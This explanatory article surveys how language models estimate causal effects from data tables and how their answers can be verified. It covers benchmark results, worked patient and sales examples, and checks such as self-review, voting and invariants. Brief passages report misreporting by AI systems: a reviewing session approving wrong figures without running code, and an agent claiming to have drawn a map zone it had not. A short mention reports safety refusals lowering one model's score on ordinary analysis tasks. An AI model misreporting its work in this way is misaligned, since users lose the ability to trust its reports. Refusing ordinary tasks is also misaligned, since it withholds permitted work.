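Misreading one of the two treated mild patients removes four-fifths of the adjusted effect. Those two patients have to stand in for all ten mild cases when the formula estimates what would happen if everyone got the treatment. One wrong outcome therefore halves the estimated recovery rate for half of the table. In general, a misread outcome changes the adjusted effect by:

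(group's share of all patients) / (number of patients in the group with the same treatment)

Misreading one treated mild patient's outcome changes the adjusted effect by 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. For an untreated mild patient, the change is 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625. Any misread outcome changes the raw difference by 0.10, so adjustment magnifies errors in small groups and reduces them in large ones. If a model makes both of the errors that involve a group of two, the adjusted effect becomes −0.1875, and the treatment looks harmful.

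Chance can change the estimated effect as much as misreading can. If one of the treated mild patients had happened not to recover, the correct adjusted effect would be only +0.0625, so 20 patients are too few to show whether the treatment works.

Even a large table can have too few patients in each group to compare treatments, because analysts usually need to adjust for more than one column. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 groups, so 2,000 patients leave an average of 31 in each combination of group and treatment. Ten characteristics produce 1,024 groups, and the average falls below one. Statisticians then use a regression or another model to use information from similar groups. A language model reading the table directly would have to do this in its written reasoning, over thousands of rows.

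### What happens when models read the records directly

There is little evidence on how well models estimate causal effects by reading data directly. Wang and colleagues observed in December 2024 that models asked for an average treatment effect often replied with a list of steps or a piece of code and no answer. They mention this in passing, in a paper about writing better prompts, and give no rate. They dealt with it by switching to a tool that runs code.

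*LLM4Causal* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) includes ChatGPT conversations in which a user asked a causal question about a dataset. In one, ChatGPT analysed correlation instead. For the 20 patients, the correlation between treatment and recovery is about −0.10, so a reader who took it for the effect would conclude that the treatment does harm. These are single conversations from 2023, and Jiang and colleagues chose them to show why people needed their system.

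GPT-4 also went wrong in the steps before and after the calculation. It made errors in 31% of cases when turning a causal question into a structured request that named the task, the treatment and the outcome. When it explained numerical results in words, 25% of its explanations contained false or inappropriate statements, such as confusing the outcome with the treatment or describing an effect as a correlation.

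Du, Chen and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They built 75 datasets of more than 500 rows each around 15 common pitfalls in causal analysis, including Simpson's paradox. Ten models from 2025 or earlier answered questions from the raw data, and then again by writing code and interpreting its output. GPT-4o marked the answers against a list of points. These are percentages of the available points for six of the models:

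| Model | Confounding, direct reading | Confounding, code | All pitfalls, direct reading | All pitfalls, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41.4 | 62.0 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3 | 47.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 25.9 | 38.6 | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.1 | 37.2 | 24.4 | 31.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.7 | 32.9 | 26.2 | 29.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.3 | 4.7 | 14.4 | 7.7 |

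Using code raised the five stronger models' scores by 13 to 30 points on confounding but by only 2 to 12 points overall. Mistral-7B lost points because its code often failed. The scores include credit for explanation and method as well as numbers, so they don't measure how often a model calculated the right effect.

Hints made a large difference. The easiest version of each question could name the confounder and tell the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asked only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Between the easiest and hardest versions, o4-mini's score fell from 60.7% to 17.8% when it read the table directly, and from 56.7% to 32.8% when it used code. Someone asking about their own records is more likely to ask a question like the hardest version.

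Models can also base a causal answer on names instead of the data, as they did in the tests with column names. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called a drink beneficial when it was labelled "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was labelled "UltraSugar", regardless of which effect the data contained.

Models that know about Simpson's paradox can still misapply it. In another test, the models had to decide whether Dutch figures on research grants showed bias in favour of men. All of them got it wrong. Some took the raw percentages as evidence of bias, and others attributed them to Simpson's paradox. Du and colleagues found that women weren't applying disproportionately to the more competitive fields, which rules out the paradox, and that no field showed a statistically clear difference between men and women.

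The most direct test comes from Netflix. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same analysis plan with different amounts of help. One version pasted the full dataset into the prompt, others let the model write and run code, and the last used the team's prepared workflow.

One test uses a well-known study of a job-training programme. The original experiment found that training raised 1978 earnings by an average of $1,794. Researchers make the problem harder by replacing the experiment's control group with people from one of two general surveys, who differ greatly from the trainees. A raw comparison then gives an effect of −$15,205 with one survey and −$8,498 with the other.

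Chou and colleagues resampled the rows, renamed the columns and added a known amount to the trainees' earnings, because a model might have memorized the $1,794. With the whole table in its prompt, Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer by about 80 cents for every dollar they added, so it was using the data. This doesn't show that it was adjusting correctly, because a raw difference in mean earnings would change by the full dollar and still be wrong by more than $10,000.

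The model's accuracy was poor, and neither direct reading nor the model's own code gave reliable estimates. Only the prepared workflow came reasonably close, with a median error of 19% on one survey and 52% on the other. It also did best on ten synthetic datasets, recovering the true effect in nine. The team that built the workflow ran the test, which covered one model and a handful of problems, but it is recent and includes direct reading of the full data.

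### Free code and prepared tools

Researchers have tested causal analysis with code more often than by direct reading, including in some of Mathematica's tasks on census records. An early comparison suggests that the kind of code matters a great deal. In *Causal Agent based on Large Language Model*, Han, Kuang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on CausalTQA, a benchmark they created. The model got 35.0% of the average treatment effects right when it wrote its own program and 98.1% (157 of 160) when it used prepared tools.

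With the tools, GPT-3.5 only had to fill in a form with details such as the file and the columns to use, and a standard statistics library ran the analysis. The user's question named the columns to adjust for. All three failures came from mistakes in filling in the form. Without the tools, the model misspelled column names, called functions it hadn't defined and tried to reload data already in memory, even though it had an example program to copy.

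The comparison favours the tools, because the model could call them repeatedly but could run its own program only once. Current models make far fewer basic programming errors than GPT-3.5 did, so the 35.0% figure is only of historical interest.

Newer models can still fail badly when they write a statistical method from scratch. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT Codex 5.2 in June 2026 for *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), using 7,700 datasets from a 2016 competition. The competition's organisers had taken 58 columns from a real study and generated the treatments and outcomes themselves, so they knew the true effects. Each team had to submit a single program to analyse all the datasets without seeing any of them. Perrett and colleagues gave Codex the same instructions 20 times and ran the 20 programs.

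Three programs failed to run. Eight had errors comparable to those of mid-ranking experts in the competition, and none matched the best. Four did worse. The remaining five were far off. Three of these had typical errors of about 3, 1,160 and 2,573 standard deviations of the outcome, and the other two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. For comparison, researchers usually consider an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

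The measure of typical error here squares each error before averaging, so a few extreme results can dominate it. An error of 10 trillion standard deviations in one dataset would produce the smaller of the two largest figures, even if the program got the other 7,699 exactly right. The figures therefore don't show how often these programs failed. A user would also notice an effect of a billion standard deviations, but could easily accept a program that is wrong by half of one.

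All eight better programs used an existing package called grf. The five worst all used Codex's own code for a form of weighting, which is another way to adjust. Weighting counts each patient in inverse proportion to their estimated chance of getting the treatment they got. In the 20 records, a mild case had a 2 in 10 chance of treatment, so each treated mild patient counts five times, while each treated severe patient counts 1.25 times. The weighted recovery rates are 75% with treatment and 43.75% without, a difference of +0.3125, the same as before.

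The method becomes unstable when an estimated chance is close to zero. A treated patient whose estimated chance of treatment was one in a million would count a million times, unless the program limits the weights. Perrett and colleagues traced the extreme results to conceptual mistakes in the code, such as weighting the sample incorrectly or giving extra weight to the records with the largest estimation errors.

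Codex could not test its programs on the data, so it could not fix the three that failed to run. The conceptual mistakes produced no error messages.

Weak overlap between the treated and the untreated can affect the answer to a business question, as an analysis of Netflix's own records shows. Chou and colleagues wanted to know whether a new kind of entertainment made members more likely to keep subscribing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a regression and returned a polished report. Using the prepared workflow, the same model estimated an effect only a quarter as large as the regression's.

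Most members had almost no chance of trying the new entertainment, and the early adopters were probably unusually keen users anyway. The workflow detected this and dropped members whose estimated chance of trying it was below 10% or above 90%, so its smaller estimate applies only to the members who remain. The case shows how much the estimate depends on the method, but it can't show which estimate is right because nobody knows the true effect.

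### Choosing a design

Adjustment is only one way to estimate an effect from records. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, test whether models choose the right approach for 174 questions, mostly from published political science papers and the rest from textbooks. They score the choice of design separately from the estimate. A design specifies the comparison that identifies the effect, the exact quantity to estimate and the columns to use. GPT-5.3, with written reasoning and Python, produced these results (the table leaves out one question about a randomised trial):

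| Design | What it compares | Type of design right | Every detail right | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cut-off | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Instrumental variable | Cases that an outside influence pushed towards or away from treatment | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |
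| Adjustment | Treated and untreated cases that are otherwise alike | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
| All 174 questions | | 81.0% | 37.9% | 13.5% |

The model usually identified the type of design but often got a detail wrong. In 42 of the 174 answers it left out columns it needed to adjust for, the error that turns +0.3125 into −0.10 in the patient example. In 10 answers it included columns it should have left out, such as ones the treatment could have affected.

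The figure of 37.9% probably understates the model's ability. Many of the failures on regression discontinuity occurred because the model and the answer key used different technical names for the effect. The low score for adjustment comes largely from 24 questions based on the same study of home visits to young children, where the model treated the study as a randomised trial and listed no columns to adjust for. These were the only adjustment questions where it chose the wrong design. Without them, it would have chosen the right type of design in 94% of cases overall.

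The estimates for adjustment questions were the most accurate, with a median error of 4.0%, even though fewer than half of those questions had the right design. Some estimates with the wrong design must therefore have been close to the reference. Either the model's program adjusted for the relevant columns anyway, or adjustment made little difference in those datasets. An accurate estimate therefore doesn't prove that the model understood the design, and the same mistake could cause a large error in a table with stronger confounding.

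*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tests how correcting a model's design affects its results. Nine models first committed to a design based on a description of a published paper, then wrote a program to apply it to synthetic data built to match that paper. Across 23 papers, they got both the estimate and its standard error right in 15.0% of cases. When given the reference design and detailed rules for carrying it out, they got both right in 51.5%.

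Most of the remaining failures were programs that didn't run, partly because of strict limits on output length and on which software the models could use. Among the pairs of model and paper where the program ran both times, accuracy rose from 35.9% with the model's own design to 98.5% with the reference design. Those pairs may have been easier than the rest, but the result resembles those from the tests on flawed tables, where models could nearly always do the calculation in code once a person had made the decisions.

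It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the design itself. The researchers supplied the design and the detailed rules together, and had used Claude models to write both. The two Claude models in the test benefited most. Among the other models, the increase was from 9.3% to 39.4%. On the two newest papers, for which the researchers had fixed every rule in advance, only the Claude models improved.

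### The right direction and the wrong size

Checking only the direction of a causal effect is a weak test of an analysis, though people often summarise findings that way, for example by saying that a treatment helps. Misreading one treated mild patient changes the adjusted effect to +0.0625, which has the right sign but is only a fifth of the correct size. A hospital needs to know the size of the effect to decide whether the treatment is worth its cost.

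Another part of CausalVerify tests this with seven models and 100 synthetic scenarios. Of 426 programs that ran without an error, 66 (15.5%) failed to produce the right effect. Of these, 40 gave an estimate that was off by more than half of the reference value, and the other 26 gave no usable estimate. If estimates had to be within 10% of the reference, the failure rate would be 27.2%.

The researchers also searched each written answer for words indicating the direction of the effect. The stated direction matched the truth in 67.8% of correct analyses and 60.0% of incorrect ones. If these rates hold for the programs that ran, a correct direction raises the chance that the analysis is correct from 84.5% to only 86.0%.

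The crude keyword search partly explains this result. An estimate within 50% of the reference value must have the same sign as the reference, so a perfect reader should have found the right direction in nearly all of the correct analyses. A careful human reader would probably learn somewhat more from the stated direction.

The results from CausalReasoningBenchmark suggest the same thing without relying on keywords. GPT-5.3's estimate and the reference effect were both statistically significant but had opposite signs on only 2 of the 174 questions. About one in six estimates fell outside the reference's 95% confidence interval, so the model got the size of an effect wrong much more often than it got the direction badly wrong.

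### When the records can't answer

Without the severity column, nobody could recover the +0.3125 from the 20 patient records, so the right reply would be that the table can't show whether the treatment works. A model that reported −0.10 as the effect would be wrong, even though its arithmetic was correct.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes questions about causal effects in its test of 12 models that can run code. Each task comes with synthetic data and a story that explains what affects what. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their land, and the question is how irrigation affects soil erosion. Soil permeability influences both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it.

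Adjustment can't remove this confounding, because the table has no column for permeability. The subsidy partly solves this problem, because it changes who irrigates without affecting erosion directly. But in general it can be used to estimate the effect only for farmers whose decision depends on the subsidy, not the average effect for all farmers. The most common reasoning error in the test was claiming to have found an effect that the data can't determine, and models usually made this error when the story included something like the subsidy.

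The test has a set of 100 tasks modelled on real datasets and a harder set of 200. Part of each score is the percentage of yes-or-no and similar decisions that the model got right, including whether to decline to answer:

| Model | Decisions right, realistic tasks | Decisions right, hard tasks | Median numerical error, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 0.155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 0.125 |
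| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 0.437 |

The numerical error is relative to a scale that depends on the task, and lower is better. Safety refusals affected Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic tasks. GPT-6 Astra made the best decisions on both sets of tasks, but GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 had smaller numerical errors than it did on the hard set. Newer models are clearly better than GPT-5.5, but a model that is good at estimating effects isn't necessarily good at recognising when it can't estimate one.

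Leban and colleagues found that even models that correctly answered nearly every answerable question declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The stories also make the task easier than ordinary analysis, because they state the causal relationships. All 12 models could reconstruct these relationships from the text almost perfectly. A hospital's table doesn't show that doctors gave the treatment mainly to severe cases, so the user has to supply that fact.

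The models also understated the uncertainty of their estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time on both sets of tasks. In three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow.

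## Checking the answer

A mean that leaves out a row looks as normal as a correct one, and so does an interval that is too narrow, so someone has to go looking for the error. The common checks catch different things:

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model reviews its answer | A row count that doesn't match the file | A misreading that the review repeats |
| Repeating the question | A random slip in addition | A row that the model skips every time |
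| Asking a second model | A fact that only one model misremembers | An ambiguous column that both misread |
| Recomputing by another route | Blank cells that one method skips and the other counts | A wrong column used in both |
| Testing invariants | Lost or invented rows | A typing error in a cell |
| A person reads the code | A program that measures the wrong thing | A bad value in a row the reader never sees |

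### Two reviews with GPT-5.6

The simplest check is to give a model its own answer and ask whether it is right. *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, an article on the data-science website KDnuggets, describes such a test with two models from 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra gave quick answers about three small files, and GPT-5.6 Luna worked on the same files without time pressure.

| File | Question | Terra's answer | What the file supports |
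|---|---|---|---|
| 40 orders | What is the average delivery time? | 2.6 days | 6.09 days from order to delivery, for the 22 orders that had arrived |
| 40 orders | Is shipping getting faster? | Yes, from 3.2 days in week 1 to 1.0 in week 3 | No conclusion, because most of the latest orders had not arrived |
| 59 rows of regional sales | Which region performs best? | APAC (Asia-Pacific), with "$3.68M" and 32% of sales | APAC has the highest total, 3,675.49 in unstated units, or 30.4% |
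| 352 Olympic entries | Does height help to win a medal? | Barely, as medallists are 0.3 cm taller | No conclusion, because 226 heights are blank |

The 2.6 days cover the time from shipping to delivery, not the wait before shipping. The apparent speed-up comes from blank delivery dates, because 12 of the 15 orders from week 1 had arrived, but only the 3 fastest of the 10 from week 3 had. KDnuggets calls the model's conclusion backwards, but the file doesn't show a slowdown either. Terra also reported that 22 of 50 orders had delivery dates and 28 were pending, but the file has only 40 rows.

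A new session was then given each answer and its file and told to verify every number for a presentation to executives. The session that reviewed the orders ran code and corrected 50 to 40 and 28 to 18. It approved the figure of 2.6 days and the speed-up, even though it had just counted the 18 undelivered orders that explain the speed-up.

Reviewing the answer about the Olympic file made it worse. The review rightly recalculated the share of medallists by athlete instead of by entry, but didn't mention the blank heights. It gave the average heights as 176.4 cm for medallists and 175.5 cm for the rest, and concluded that taller athletes seem to win more medals. No consistent grouping of the rows produces 175.5, and the session ran no code. Terra's earlier answer, "barely", was at least right for the 126 rows with a height.

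KDnuggets argues that only reading the column names could have exposed the problem with the 2.6-day average, but a reader could also have found it from the reply's own figures, without seeing any code. The reply gave an on-time rate of 45.5% against a five-day target, which means 10 of the 22 delivered orders were on time. If the other 12 each took at least six days, they alone would account for 72 days. But an average of 2.6 days gives a total of only about 57 days for all 22 orders, so the two figures must count from different dates.

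Three files show very little about how often reviews fail. The article describes only two reviews in detail, and they fixed one of four kinds of mistake. Even if those were four independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the share of mistakes that a review fixes would run from about 1% to 81%. Another run could also have gone differently, since Luna warned about the false speed-up without prompting.

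### What a passed review is worth

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured self-checking on a larger scale. They followed ten AI agents through command-line tasks, rebuilt each agent's first complete solution and tested whether it was right. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those they detected.

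When a check did report an error, it was right 92.7% of the time. A pass was much weaker evidence, because correct solutions passed 90% of the time and wrong ones up to 39% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 2.3, which would raise an 80% chance of being right to about 90%. Agents may do worse at checking table analyses, because a command-line task often has something to test, such as whether a server starts, while an average has no known correct value to compare it with.

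A review works better if the reviewer has to measure something. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), models drew objects with computer-aided design software. When they had to measure the object before declaring it finished, silent errors fell from 22 in 156 attempts to 5. The models also declared success less often, in 81% of attempts instead of 98%. That doesn't explain the whole gain, because the number of correct objects they declared finished rose from 98 to 121. For a table, the closest equivalent is to tell the reviewing model to recompute every figure with code and show the output.

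### Why agreement can mislead

Repeating a question exposes random slips but not errors that the model makes every time.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about tables correctly, and someone asks each question three times. In one case, the errors are independent, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten numbers. In the other case, most errors repeat across the three attempts because, on 15% of the tables, something such as an unlabelled total row leads the model to the same wrong number every time. It is right 94.1% of the time on the remaining tables, so its overall accuracy is still 80%.

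| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is right | 80% | 80% |
| All three are right | 51.2% | 70.9% |
| All three give the same wrong number | 0.008% | 15.0% |
| The answer is right if all three agree | 99.98% | 82.5% |

Three matching answers are almost certainly right if errors are independent, but if errors are shared, the match raises the chance of a right answer by only 2.5 percentage points. With shared errors, asking more times and taking the most common answer would never raise accuracy above 85%, because the same wrong number would be the most common answer on the other 15% of tables. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability that every answer agrees on one wrong result the "shared-error floor".

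The analyses of the Olympic file share an error of this kind. Every run in the KDnuggets experiment dropped the blank heights and analysed the remaining rows, so another run would probably have done the same. Asking again might have helped with the speed-up, because Terra and Luna disagreed about it.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement predicts correctness, using OpenAI models from 2025. GPT-4.1 answered four-option, graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Wrong answers can easily agree when there are only three wrong options. On maths problems with answers from 0 to 999, which are more like column totals, agreement was a better guide for every model tested, but still not a strong one.

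A second model is a less independent check than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and that more accurate models share more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Both papers used multiple-choice questions. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them.

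### Reproducing an analysis from its description

A second model can check an analysis by trying to reproduce it. In *AIRepr*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025) had one model, the analyst, write a program and a description of its method. Another model, the inspector, received the description and the location of the files, but not the analyst's program, and wrote its own. They counted the analysis as reproducible if the two programs produced the same result.

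This can catch a mismatch between a model's description of its calculation and what its program does. For example, an inspector following GPT-5.5's description of the factory smell calculation would have used the coefficients named there and got a different result from the program's. But this can't catch a mistake in the method itself. An inspector told to subtract the shipping date from the delivery date would also get 2.6 days.

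Zeng and colleagues tested five analysts and three inspectors, all models from 2024 or early 2025, on 1,032 tasks from three benchmarks. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, reproducible analyses were right 64.4% of the time and the others 53.5%, leaving out programs that didn't run. The gap was largest on the hardest benchmark:

| Benchmark | Right, if reproducible | Right, if not |
|---|---|---|
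| DiscoveryBench (research questions) | 47% | 28% |
| QRData (quantitative reasoning) | 62% | 56% |
| StatQA (statistics) | 84% | 77% |

More than a third of the reproducible analyses were wrong. The link between reproducibility and correctness may also come partly from easy tasks, which both models get right and which are simple to describe. The link was weak for o3-mini, one of the strongest analysts. On QRData, 58% of its reproducible analyses were right, compared with 66% of its others, a difference that could be due to chance.

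Making analyses more reproducible does not always make them more accurate. Zeng and colleagues had the analyst rewrite its description and program whenever the inspector failed to reproduce the result. On DiscoveryBench, this raised o3-mini's share of reproducible analyses from 55.2% to 71.5%, but its accuracy went from 31.8% to 31.0%. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy on the rewritten analyses rose by about four points. The rewriting mostly made the descriptions clearer, which helps a person who has to judge the method.

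### Invariants

An invariant is a relationship that must hold if a calculation is right, whatever numbers are in the table. Third Bit's *Coding*, a guide to programming with language models, recommends several. A reader can test them without a second opinion, often with a spreadsheet formula.

**The rows kept and the rows dropped should add up to the rows in the file.** The comparison of heights used 126 of 352 rows, so it dropped 226, and reporting that number would prompt readers to ask why. The total has to be counted from the file, because an invented total can also add up. Terra's 22 delivered and 28 pending orders match its invented total of 50. This check doesn't catch wrong values in the rows kept, such as a 12 that should be a 2.

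**Group totals add up to the whole.** This test catches the error in the program that added a town's total row to the rows for men and women and reported 2,000 residents, because the 480 men and 520 women add up to only 1,000. The test misses duplicate rows, because they raise a group's total and the overall total by the same amount. It would not catch the three duplicates in the sales file's US West region, which inflate that region's total by 30.3%.

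Those duplicates may affect which region ranks first. KDnuggets divides sales by years of data, which puts US West ahead of APAC by 290.9 to 245.0. If the 290.9 includes the duplicates, removing them would lower it to about 223 and put APAC back ahead of US West.

**Shares should add up to 100%.** Terra put APAC's share of sales at 32% instead of 30.4%. Adding the correct shares of the other seven regions gives 101.6%. The test needs every share, so the user has to ask for all of them. It also doesn't detect rows that are left out of every share. For example, 45.5% of the delivered orders were on time and 54.5% were late, which adds up to 100% even though the 18 orders that hadn't arrived are left out.

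**Shuffling the rows should not change the answer.** Suppose a model reading the delivery log directly always skips the fifth row. In the original order, it misses order E and gets a mean of 3.6 days. With the rows reversed, it misses order B and gets 5.4, so at least one answer is wrong. The shuffled copies that helped models find bad rows use the same idea. The test doesn't catch typing errors or the use of a wrong column, because shuffling affects neither. It also doesn't apply to questions about order, such as the change from one row to the next, unless the table has a date or number to sort by.

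Recomputing a figure by another method works similarly. Third Bit suggests calculating a mean with the built-in function, then again by dividing the sum by the number of rows. For the 40 orders, the built-in function gives 2.59 days from shipping to delivery, while 57 days divided by 40 rows gives 1.43. The second figure isn't a meaningful average, but the difference shows that some cells are blank. If both methods skip the blanks, the results match and the check misses them.

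Another test in the guide is to run the program on made-up data with a known answer. This would have exposed the causal programs from Codex that were off by billions of standard deviations. It wouldn't expose a misunderstanding in the program if the user built the same misunderstanding into the made-up data.

### Checks that run automatically

Software can apply such tests while a model works. Yan and colleagues built an agent whose software checks its steps against fixed rules. The software would reject the search for "United States" in a column that uses "USA" and show the model the actual values. It rejects a search only when it has a complete list of the column's values, because a value missing from a preview may still appear further down. Under another rule, the software asks for a matching condition when a program combines two tables without one.

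On the same 1,054 tasks and with the same model, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and this agent made 289. Part of the difference arises because this agent explores files more thoroughly. It made 377 silent errors with its rules, feedback and automatic repairs switched off, so switching them on cut silent errors by about a quarter.

The improvement depended on the kind of error. Among delivered answers, mistakes in transforming data, such as faulty joins, fell from 12.4% with DS-STAR to 3.7%. Mistakes in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A rule can check whether "USA" appears in the column, but not whether the question was about the USA.

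A checking model can also run code of its own. In Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, a 2025 Qwen model made 16 attempts at each question in a benchmark of financial data analysis, and different methods picked the final answer:

| Method of choosing | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Six existing checkers that score each step by reading it | 23.6% to 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 36.9% |
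| Majority vote | 38.0% |
| A specially trained checker that runs code | 40.9% |

The existing checkers, mostly built for mathematics, did worse than a simple vote. In a separate example, an agent reported drawing a coloured zone on a map when it hadn't, and a checker approved the step because the program had run. The new checker can inspect such results, but its lead over voting is only about three points, which could be due to chance. Both methods still got about 60% of the questions wrong.

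### A person reading the code

Even someone who isn't good at programming can read the line of code that subtracts the shipping date from the delivery date and see that the 2.6 days measure the time from shipping to delivery. To judge whether that is the right measure, they need to know which delivery time the business cares about.

Longer programs are harder to check, even for experts. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study, look for errors in its code and propose further tests.

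| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found, on average | Minor errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People helped by ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT in the lead | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The researchers who worked without ChatGPT found more than twice as many major errors as those who used it. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o at the time, so the gap may be smaller with current models. Reproduction rates were high, but rerunning a program doesn't show that its result is correct. Some of the studies had known coding errors, and faulty code gives the same faulty result when rerun.

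Reading the code isn't enough if the model's reply goes beyond the program's output. Luna ran its queries on the sales file and correctly wrote that APAC was 32% ahead of northern Europe. In the same paragraph, it put APAC more than 60% above the two US regions combined. APAC's total is 3,675.49 and the combined US total is 3,575.70, a gap of 2.8%. To catch that error, a reader has to look for each number from the reply in the program's output, or recalculate it from the totals.
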